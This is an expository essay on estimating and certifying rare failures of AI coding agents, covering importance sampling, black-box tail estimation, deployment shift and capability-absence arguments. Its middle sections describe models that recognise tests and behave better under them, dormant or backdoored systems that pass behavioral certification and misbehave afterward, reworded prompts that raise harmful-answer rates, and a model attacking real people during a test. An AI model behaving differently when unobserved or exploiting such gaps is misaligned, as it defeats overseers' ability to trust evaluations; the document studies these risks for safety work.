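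Even if the distribution stays the same, the extrapolation is valid only if the line continues beyond the data. The agent described earlier always deletes files on one arrangement of Windows junctions, which it meets in one run out of ten billion. The 1,000 test tasks are unlikely to include that arrangement, and if they don't, the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Extrapolation works for risks that grow gradually from one task to the next, but not for a separate cause of failure that never came up in the test. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while going from 1,000 tasks to a year's 3.65 billion requires a factor of more than three million.

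### Sampling from an altered model

The example assumed that the lab knew p(x) for each of its 1,000 tasks. An agent can delete data through countless commands, so no single pass through the model gives the probability of a deletion. If p(x) is one in a million, the lab would have to run that task about 10 million times to see ten deletions. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The lab draws outputs from an altered version of the agent that deletes data much more often, and corrects for the alteration.

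Keep the task x fixed. Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces the output y, let A(y) be the same probability for the altered agent, and let F(y) be 1 if y contains a deletion and 0 otherwise. Then

p(x) = Σ P(y) · F(y) = Σ A(y) · [P(y)/A(y)] · F(y),

where both sums run over all possible outputs. The second sum is an average over outputs of the altered agent. The lab can therefore draw N outputs from the altered agent, give each one that contains a deletion the weight P(y)/A(y), and divide the total weight by N:

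estimate of p(x) = (1/N) · Σ F(y_i) · P(y_i)/A(y_i).

Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, so the lab can calculate the weight of any output it has drawn. The estimate is correct on average if the altered agent has some chance of producing every failing output the original could produce.

Suppose the agent can cause a deletion on some task by two routes. It may write a delete command that is too broad, or it may move a file onto another and overwrite it. The table gives the chance of each route for the original agent and two altered versions, assuming that all outputs on a route have the same weight.

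| Route | Original agent | Balanced version | Weight | Lopsided version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad delete command | 2 × 10^-7 | 2% | 10^-5 | 20% | 10^-6 |
| Overwritten file | 8 × 10^-7 | 8% | 10^-5 | 0.0001% | 0.8 |

The true elicitation probability is 10^-6. In 1,000 samples from the balanced version, the lab should see about 100 deletions, each with a weight of 10^-5. The estimate is then 100 × 10^-5 / 1,000 = 10^-6, which matches the true probability. Plain sampling would need a million runs, on average, to find one deletion.

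Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to models that usually refuse harmful requests. They began with plain sampling, to see how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

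To build the altered model, the researchers compared the original's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference is a direction associated with refusal, and removing part of it makes refusals less common. They kept the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates agreed with plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

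The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, so they can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also report far smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10^-12, and these may or may not be accurate. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and mistakes by the judge model that classifies answers as harmful or not carry over into the estimates. They tested it only on single answers, not on long conversations or agents.

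They also showed that a precise estimate for one input can be far off for similar inputs. They had a second model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without optimizing the new wordings to elicit harmful answers. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with one of the new wordings. A certificate for a task therefore has to cover the ways people will phrase it.

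Estimates for many inputs can be used to make a forecast like the one by Jones and colleagues. If F(τ) is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new inputs has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of the reworded requests and predicted the results for the other 70 percent well. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request ended up in both groups. Forecasting the risk of an entirely new kind of request would be harder.

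### Estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues used importance sampling for much rarer events. They trained the altered model by adjusting the original's weights, rewarding changes that made the event more likely and penalizing token probabilities that moved far from the original's. They tested 319 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9, on GPT-2 Small and on a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Both are far smaller than a frontier model.

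Most of the events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probability another way. At each step of an ordinary sample, the model assigns some probability to the target token even if it picks a different one. The sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance is correct on average, and it is accurate even for a token that almost never appears. There is no such shortcut for an event like "the agent deletes data it was not asked to delete".

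For events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95 percent of the estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. Training the altered model takes far more computation than drawing a thousand samples from it, but the average saving was still more than 800-fold with training included.

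The efficiency gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When the event required three particular words in any order, the largest gain was 11-fold, and for the more common of these events the method was less efficient than plain sampling. An unrequested deletion by a coding agent is probably closer to this case, since it can involve several steps in different orders. It also comes after thousands of tokens rather than 50, and small mismatches between the two models can accumulate because the weight is a product over all the tokens.

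Training also needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, because at first the event almost never occurs. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. The event requires that command. Attempts without the permissions only waste samples, whereas a signal that misses some cases of the event does more damage.

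### When the altered model misses a route

The lopsided version in the table shows how the estimate can come out too low. It could easily result from training that rewards delete commands, since overwriting a file doesn't use one. In 1,000 samples, the lab would see about 200 deletions, all from broad delete commands and each with a weight of 10^-6. The estimate would be 2 × 10^-7, one fifth of the true value.

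Nothing in the results would look wrong, because there are plenty of deletions, their weights are equal, and repeating the procedure will give almost the same number. The lopsided version overwrites a file only once in a million samples. If one of the 1,000 samples were an overwrite, its weight of 0.8 would raise the estimate to 8 × 10^-4, which is 800 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average, because one such overestimate in every 1,000 repetitions balances 999 underestimates, but a lab that runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

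During training, Yang and colleagues monitor the effective sample size, a standard measure of how evenly the weights are spread. They warn that it can stay high while the samples miss entire routes to the event. The samples contain no information about routes that the altered model never takes.

The lab could try to protect itself by drawing a tenth of its samples from the original agent and calculating the weights for the mixture. No weight could then exceed 10, but this ceiling makes no difference in the example, where an overwritten file would still have a weight of about 0.8 and turn up only about once in a million samples. Only the tenth of the samples from the original agent could reveal a route that the altered version never takes. If no such route appears in N samples, the 3/n rule limits its probability to 30/N. To rule out a missed route with a probability of 2.7 × 10^-10, the lab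 would again need about 11 billion runs of the unaltered agent for this task alone. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed for an estimate, but not for a guarantee, unless the lab has some other reason to believe that it knows all the routes.

### Rare inputs to a model seen only from outside

An auditor or customer usually can't alter a model or read its token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only prompts and responses. To estimate how often random inputs lead to an extreme response, the method splits that small probability into several larger ones.

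In one experiment, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sign that the model is wasting computation. Eshra and colleagues started with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, and kept a change only if the new response also reached 878 tokens. This gave them a new group of 1,000, in which the longest tenth reached 1,719 tokens. In the next group, the longest tenth reached 8,118 tokens, and in the last group about a third of the responses reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of these shares:

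0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10^-4.

The whole procedure took 3,700 runs. The same number of plain random prompts would have produced about one such response on average, which is too few for a useful estimate.

The result depends heavily on how the random prompts are generated. Eshra and colleagues generated 40-token strings from random numbers and another language model's vocabulary, so the prompts don't resemble a sample of what users write. When they switched to a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the chance of an overlong response fell from 55 percent to 0.9 percent. They describe their numbers as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

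Eshra and colleagues removed randomness from the open models' outputs by always choosing the most likely token. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with the providers' default sampling, so output randomness also affects those estimates. In four comparisons, all on open models, the estimates agreed well with plain sampling, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

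The method also needs near misses, such as an 8,000-token response in a search for one of 20,000. A lab testing a coding agent could try counting the files the agent changes outside the folder the user named. But if the agent behaves perfectly on every task similar to the one where it deletes data, the search has no near misses to guide it and will probably never reach that task. As with importance sampling, the estimate would then be too low without any warning.

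### Lower bounds from a partial search

Nazeri and colleagues avoid the problem of missed routes by claiming only a lower bound. They keep the prompt fixed and treat the possible outputs as a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each run produces only one output, so the probabilities of different failing outputs can be added. If a search finds one failing output with a probability of 2 × 10^-7 and another with 10^-7, the elicitation probability is at least 3 × 10^-7, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

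This bound doesn't depend on a confidence level, and it holds however the search chose its branches, so the search can use unreliable hints. Nazeri and colleagues follow branches that are fairly probable and on which the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers. They assume that once an output becomes harmful, nothing later can make it harmless, so the search can stop there and count the probability of the whole branch. This assumption suits deletions, provided the certificate counts a deletion even if the agent later restores the file.

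In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was given a harmful request at a temperature of 1.0. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10^-7. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and its 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 5.2 percent. In another case, the search found a harmful answer that followed a token so unlikely that plain sampling would rarely have chosen it. These tests graded answers by checking for terms on a forbidden list, so the proofs cover only the appearance of those terms.

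A lower bound on a single task can refute a certificate. Suppose one common task makes up one in 1,000 of the coding agent's runs, and a search proves that the agent deletes data on it with a probability of at least 4 × 10^-7. That task alone adds at least 4 × 10^-10 to the overall rate, which is above the limit of 2.7 × 10^-10. The lab therefore can't sign, however the agent behaves on other tasks.

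A search that finds no failures proves only that the probability is at least zero. To support a certificate, the lab needs an upper bound, and the tree gives one only if the search covers nearly all of the probability:

p(x) ≤ 1 − (total probability of the outputs that the search has found harmless).

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 tokens in a run and gives its preferred token a probability of 99 percent at every step. Its most likely output then has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. For every task in the operating domain, the lab would have to examine an enormous number of outputs before the total probability of the unexamined ones fell below one in a billion. A search can find failures by examining only the right outputs, but an upper bound on the failure rate has to account for all the outputs nobody examined. Random sampling can provide that bound, with the number of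 runs set by the 3/n rule. To get it with fewer runs, a lab would need a method that covers many outputs at once, such as a mathematical proof or an estimate deduced from the model's weights.

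## When behavior can change after the test

A certificate covers runs after the test. Counting clean runs, extrapolating from risky inputs and sampling from an altered model all describe the agent as it was during the test, on the tasks the lab gave it. After release, customers may bring different tasks, and some people may look for inputs that make the agent fail. The agent may also behave differently when nobody is testing it, which testing alone cannot rule out.

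### A change in the mix of tasks

The tested failure rate is the sum of D(x) · p(x) over all inputs. After release the shares D(x) change to some D′(x), while the elicitation probabilities p(x) stay the same as long as the lab leaves the agent alone. If no input is more than w times as common in real use as in the test, then

Σ D′(x) · p(x) ≤ w · Σ D(x) · p(x).

The deployment rate is therefore at most w times the tested rate, and the limit after n clean runs rises from 3/n to 3w/n. This allows for the worst case, in which the agent fails on exactly those inputs whose share grew the most. Suppose the mix of tasks in the running example changes like this:

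| Kind of task | Share of test runs | Share of real runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| Cleaning up folders | 9.9% | 24.9% | 2.5 |
| Work on network drives | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| Work on database servers | 0 | 0.1% | infinite |

Without the database servers, w would be 50. A certified limit of one expected deletion a year would rise to 50, and the lab would need 545 billion clean runs instead of 10.9 billion to bring it back to one.

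No finite w covers the database servers, because the lab never tested one. The agent could delete data on every such run, which would make 10,000 deletions a day. If e is the share of real runs on tasks missing from the test, r is the tested rate, and w covers only the tasks that the test did include, the limit on the deployment rate is

w · r + e.

To meet the target, e alone would have to be below 2.7 × 10^-10, which is less than one run a year on an untested kind of task.

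The lab can't calculate w before release, because it doesn't yet have the real shares to compare with the test. Even afterward, a table of broad kinds gives too low a value for w. The ratio for a broad kind is an average of the ratios for its parts, so splitting the kinds more finely can only raise w. For example, network drives as a whole may have become 50 times as common while one model of drive became 500 times as common.

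When a new model replaces an old one in the same product, past traffic is a reasonable guide to how the new one will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how much the mix of conversations matters in ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in conversations from GPT-5.2's time and from its own, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The change in conversations alone would have made their forecast for any one kind wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

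That error is small, but it concerns failures spread over many kinds of conversation. The error can be much larger for the agent that always fails on one arrangement of Windows junctions. When the large customer in that example signed up, the arrangement went from one run in ten billion to one in a million, a w of 10,000. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, and they warn that their results provide little evidence about a model that can suddenly do new things. OpenAI had to pause the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents that its tests had not prevented. It concluded that tests should match real use in run length as well as in the mix of tasks.

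### People who look for failures

If one attempt causes the event with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At the certified limit of 2.7 × 10^-10, someone submitting random tasks would need about 2.5 billion attempts for an even chance of causing a deletion, and few people would try that many. But an attacker can choose the input, and the risk then depends on p(x) for that input, which may be far above the average.

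In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, rewording one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. With the original wording, an attacker would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful answer. With the new wording, ten attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one. Someone who finds such a wording can publish it, so that others can use it without having to search for it themselves.

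An attacker can make a rare input arbitrarily common, so w doesn't help here. A certificate can exclude deliberate attacks from its operating domain, as Levy and Perl's does. That is a large exclusion for a coding agent, which reads web pages and code packages written by strangers. If the certificate doesn't exclude attacks, the lab has to limit p(x) on every input an attacker could reach, which is an every-input claim.

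### Singh's theorem

So far we have assumed that p(x) stays fixed. Dormant behavior is behavior that does not appear in testing but would appear under some condition of use. For example, carmakers have installed defeat devices that kept emissions low during official tests but not on the road. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test of its behavior will find. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a backdoor trained into a language model can survive ordinary safety training.

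In October 2026 a theorem put a number on what a test leaves open. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an evaluator who sees only a system's behavior and an outside attacker who can interfere with the system. The theorem has these premises:

- During the test, the attacked system is indistinguishable from a sound one. Matching the failure rate is not enough: everything the evaluator can observe must have the same probability distribution.
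- The attacker can tell that the evaluator has issued the certificate, and the evaluator cannot revoke it.
- Nobody inspects the runs that follow, and the attacker can still interfere with them.

The evaluator must also be willing to certify sound systems, since an evaluator who refuses every system never certifies an unsound one. Let γ be the highest acceptable chance of refusing a sound system, p the failure rate of a sound system, v the failure rate under attack, and H the number of runs after certification.

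The proof uses a technique called coupling. Imagine a sound system and a dormant one side by side. Because their observations have the same distribution, one can set up the comparison so that both produce exactly the same results in the test, and give the evaluator the same random choices in both cases. The evaluator then certifies both at the same moment, or neither. After certification, the attacker switches on, and each run adds v − p expected failures compared with the sound system. The evaluator certifies the sound system with probability at least 1 − γ, and therefore the dormant one too. The expected number of extra failures is at least

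H(v − p)(1 − γ).

Take one day of the coding agent's use, with H at 10 million runs. If a sound agent never deletes data (p = 0), the dormant one does so in 1 percent of runs (v = 0.01), and the evaluator refuses at most 5 percent of sound agents (γ = 0.05), the attacker can cause at least

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 95,000

extra deletions.

The formula includes neither the length of the test nor its confidence level. A stricter test requires more clean runs, but a dormant agent can produce as many as a sound one. Suppose the lab completes all 10.9 billion runs and certifies only if none contains a deletion. A sound agent with p = 0 always passes, so γ is zero and the figure rises to 100,000 a day. Refusing half of all sound agents at random would only halve that figure. Waiting longer before certifying doesn't help if the agent does the same number of runs afterward.

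The theorem doesn't contradict the 3/n rule, which limits the chance of certifying an agent whose failure rate is high during the test. The dormant agent's rate is low during the test, but the lab can't infer that it will stay low afterward. The lab can block the attack by making one of the theorem's premises false, for instance by monitoring the agent after release and revoking the certificate when failures appear.

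Singh also tested whether such attacks work in practice. In a simulation of cooperating robots, the planned movements brought the robots too close together in 34 of the 36 episodes after certification. For simulated banking agents, Singh continued each of 48 certified test histories twice, once with the attack and once without. The agents violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 without it, where one further task timed out.

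In another experiment, Singh gave the attacker, a language model, only unreliable hints about when certification happened. On average, the attacker put the chance that certification had already happened at 7 percent during the test and 74 percent afterward, compared with 14 and 49 percent when the hints were meaningless. The useful hints raised violations after certification from 1.41 to 2.07 per series of eight tasks, although the increase was no longer clear when Singh filled in missing results in the least favorable way. An attacker may therefore not need to see the certificate to change its behavior after certification.

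### From an attacker to the model itself

Singh considers an attacker who wants to cause failures and uses a model that may have no disposition to cause them. But the proof uses only probabilities, so it applies equally to a model that is itself disposed to switch its behavior. It is still unclear whether the proof's premises are realistic for such a model.

Unlike an attacker, who can read the lab's announcement, a model has to infer from its input whether a run is a test, and it can be wrong. Suppose the agent deletes data with probability v when it classifies a run as real, and never when it classifies it as a test. If it classifies a fraction a of test runs and a fraction b of real runs as real, its tested rate is a · v and its deployment rate is b · v. The ratio b/a plays the same role as w. If the lab can make its tests hard to tell from real use, the ratio is close to 1 and the test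 results carry over. If the agent recognizes every test, a is zero and the ratio is infinite, which is Singh's case.

A model is harder to catch if it assumes that every run might be a test and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is not being tested. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) calls the ability to be sure of this "deployment awareness". Realistic tests would not expose such a model, because it waits for evidence that no test contains. If one in 1,000 real runs contained such evidence, and the model deleted data in 1 percent of those runs, it would make 100 deletions a day across 10 million real runs and none in testing. Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never sure.

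Singh's evaluator sees only behavior, but the lab can also read the model's written reasoning and examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If a dormant agent's activations differ from a sound agent's, an evaluator who can interpret them can tell the two agents apart, and the theorem doesn't apply. Labs have begun to use activations to find out how often their models recognize tests.

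### How often models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Anthropic measured it in the audits for Claude Mythos 5.2, which automatically put the model in situations meant to bring out bad behavior. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

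A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic did not publish the effect. The score shows that awareness influenced a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't correct the audit results even roughly. The complaint seems fair to me, because 43 percent is consistent with a true rate of misbehavior equal to the measured rate or many times higher.

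Stated awareness is easier to measure, but it is an unreliable guide to internal awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six models' activations distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, but this did not predict whether a model would mention the difference or how strongly it would act on it. A lab that searches only the written reasoning for remarks about tests can therefore miss a lot of internal awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a harmless marker in its answers during tests and not to mention tests in its reasoning.

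*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of stated awareness of being tested that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had seen in any model. Its reasoning mentioned Apollo by name. METR, another outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not be hiding misaligned goals and rated its agreement as "Uncertain", partly because a test meant to catch misbehavior reveals less about a model that recognizes the test.

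### What recognition does to behavior

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is being tested and see how its behavior changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment in an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

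A lab that ran only the labeled version would have underestimated the rate about fivefold. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment. It also covers only one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of the other traps, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

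Researchers can also weaken a model's awareness that it is being tested. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes suppressing an internal representation that distinguishes tests from conversations. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, and random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. This is better evidence than comparing transcripts where the model is aware of the test with transcripts where it isn't, since the two sets may differ in other ways. But suppressing one representation may leave others that make the same distinction.

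The UK AI Security Institute encountered this effect while investigating an incident in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put several models in simulations of the incident. Models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally did not attack, and the researchers think this may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from one set of experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

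In the original incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 mistakenly described real people as simulated and carried on. A coding agent could likewise delete a customer's real files because it mistakes them for part of a test. A lab that thinks of test awareness only as a cause of good behavior in tests would overlook this risk.

Awareness can also make test results look worse than real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, improving the results when the description was correct and worsening them when it was wrong. The gap was largest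 for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrong.

These findings are compatible. Fable 5.2's extra line mentioned that the benchmark measured behavior, which is a strong hint about its purpose. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, an earlier study of open models, had already found that the effect of test awareness on safety differs from model to model. These findings don't provide a general correction factor, so a lab would have to measure the effect for the specific model and event it wants to certify. Unrequested deletions at a rate near one in a billion are too rare for a comparison of percentages like 34 and 7.

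### Tests built from real usage

The alternative is to give the model few clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do this by replaying real conversations. They asked GPT-5.2 to label complete transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled between 98.9 and 100 percent of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labeled 5.12 percent of replayed conversations and 5.38 percent of real ones as tests.

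These figures give a rough value for b/a. GPT-5.2 classified about 94.6 percent of real conversations as real, but at most 1.1 percent of the transcripts from any ordinary evaluation. If a model's behavior depended on that judgment, its failure rate in real use could be 85 or more times the tested rate. For the replayed conversations, the ratio is almost exactly 1. The calculation doesn't cover a model whose behavior changes only when it finds rare but certain evidence of real use, because such rare cases would barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of conversations.

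Williams and colleagues also used the replay to forecast rates of misbehavior, which they could check after release. Across three models, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the real product. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were usually closer for behaviors whose rates changed by half or more.

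For a coding agent, a replay has to include the tools. Testing on live systems whether an unreleased agent deletes anything could cause the deletions the lab wants to prevent, so OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues checked the imitations with the same kind of side-by-side comparison OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

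A realistic replay is still a sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a million replayed conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million, and that old conversations may not bring out failures that depend on a model's new abilities. Replay makes it more reasonable to assume that the agent behaves in real use as it did in the test, but it doesn't reduce the 11 billion runs needed.

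### What would make a model dormant

Singh proves that a dormant system can pass any test of its behavior, but the proof doesn't show how common such systems are. Something has to make a system dormant. An outside attacker needs access, and planting a trigger requires tampering with the data or the training. A model could also become dormant unintentionally, if training rewarded good behavior in situations that look like tests and rarely checked it elsewhere. A lab that knows how it trained its model has evidence about each of these causes, so it would be unreasonable to treat a dormant system as just as likely as a sound one because both would pass.

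Some of the evidence points away from safety. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but Fable 5.2 still took far fewer shortcuts when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. This is a difference in degree and not a hidden plan, but it arose even though the developer wanted consistent behavior.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, partly on the basis of training evidence, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is closer to dormancy, it claims that the expected harm is low. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

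The more damage dormancy would do, the less likely it has to be. In the example with v at 1 percent, a dormant agent causes 95,000 extra deletions a day, or about 35 million a year. To keep the expected number of extra deletions below one a year, the signer would have to put the chance of dormancy below one in 35 million. With v at one in a million, a chance below one in 3,500 would be enough. Knowledge of how the agent was trained may well justify calling dormancy "very unlikely", but nobody has shown how to turn that knowledge into a probability as small as one in 35 million.

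## Certifying that a capability is absent

A lab that can't rule out dormant behavior might try to show that its model lacks the skill to do the harm, since the model's dispositions would no longer matter if it succeeds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes inability arguments as attempts to show that a model couldn't carry out a dangerous action, whatever its motives and however few obstacles it meets.

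The lab in the running example can't argue that its agent is unable to delete files, because any agent that can edit files can delete them. But its certificate applies only while the sandbox is on, and the sandbox protects the user's other files only if the agent can't break out of it, so the lab would like to certify that it can't.

This is a different claim from "the agent rarely breaks out". Let p(x, e) be the chance of a breakout on input x with setup e, where the setup includes the tools, the settings and any further training. A rate claim fixes the setup and limits the average of p over the operating domain. An inability claim limits the largest value:

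max p(x, e) ≤ c,

where c is close to zero and the maximum covers every input and setup within reach of users, attackers or the agent itself. Random sampling can bound an average, but it can't bound a maximum that may lie in a setup nobody tried. One deletion in a test only raises the limit on the deletion rate from 3/n to 4.74/n, while one breakout is enough to refute the claim that the agent can't break out. And if the agent fails to break out, the reason may be that the tester gave it poor instructions.

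### A skill that appears once in 1,000 tries

Suppose that, given a certain instruction, the agent breaks out in one attempt out of 1,000. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of seeing no breakout. With 3,000 attempts, the tester has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and at ten cents a run this costs 300 dollars.

Retrying helps only people who can recognize a success. A breakout is easy to recognize because a file appears where it shouldn't. In a biology laboratory, finding out whether a procedure worked may take weeks, so advice that is right once in 1,000 times is of little use.

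A tester has to make many more attempts than the attacker. If all n test attempts fail, the 3/n rule implies that an attacker with K attempts has at most about a 3K/n chance of succeeding. To keep this bound at or below 1 percent, the lab needs 300 test attempts for each attempt the attacker makes. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that means 300,000 test runs, which cost 30,000 dollars. The lab can easily afford this, but the bound holds only for the instruction and setup the lab tested.

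### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a system is safe enough, would probably rely on inability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were already relying mainly on such arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard form. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists ways the model could cause harm and designs easier "proxy tasks" that any model capable of the harm should manage. The model then fails those tasks, even after the lab has trained it to do them. To conclude that the model can't cause the harm, the lab needs four premises:

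- A model that fails the tasks could not do the harm.
- The testers came close to the best performance anyone could get from the model.
- The model was trying.
- Later tools and changes will not add much while the certificate is in force.

### Whether the tasks stand in for the harm

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: awareness of its own situation, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

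Six outside reviewers looked for severe harms that require no such stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. Privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause both incidents. Similarly, a coding agent that fails every hacking exercise could still reach files outside the sandbox if a user shared the wrong folder with it.

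Proxy tasks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

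Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The difference was not statistically significant (ratio of completion rates 0.79, 95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

This result doesn't justify certifying that the models don't help novices. The interval is consistent with access to models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold, from 6.6 to roughly 17 percent. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. They calculated that, with the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that an effect of that size is absent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled completion rate with a conventional two-sided test, they would have needed more than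 300 people in each group.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not "substantially increase" completion, but the interval for the main outcome is too wide to support that conclusion by itself.

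A truthful certificate could give the upper end of that interval and state that it applies to novices with four hours of training in using mid-2025 models. It could not cover skilled users. About 40 percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The elicitation gap

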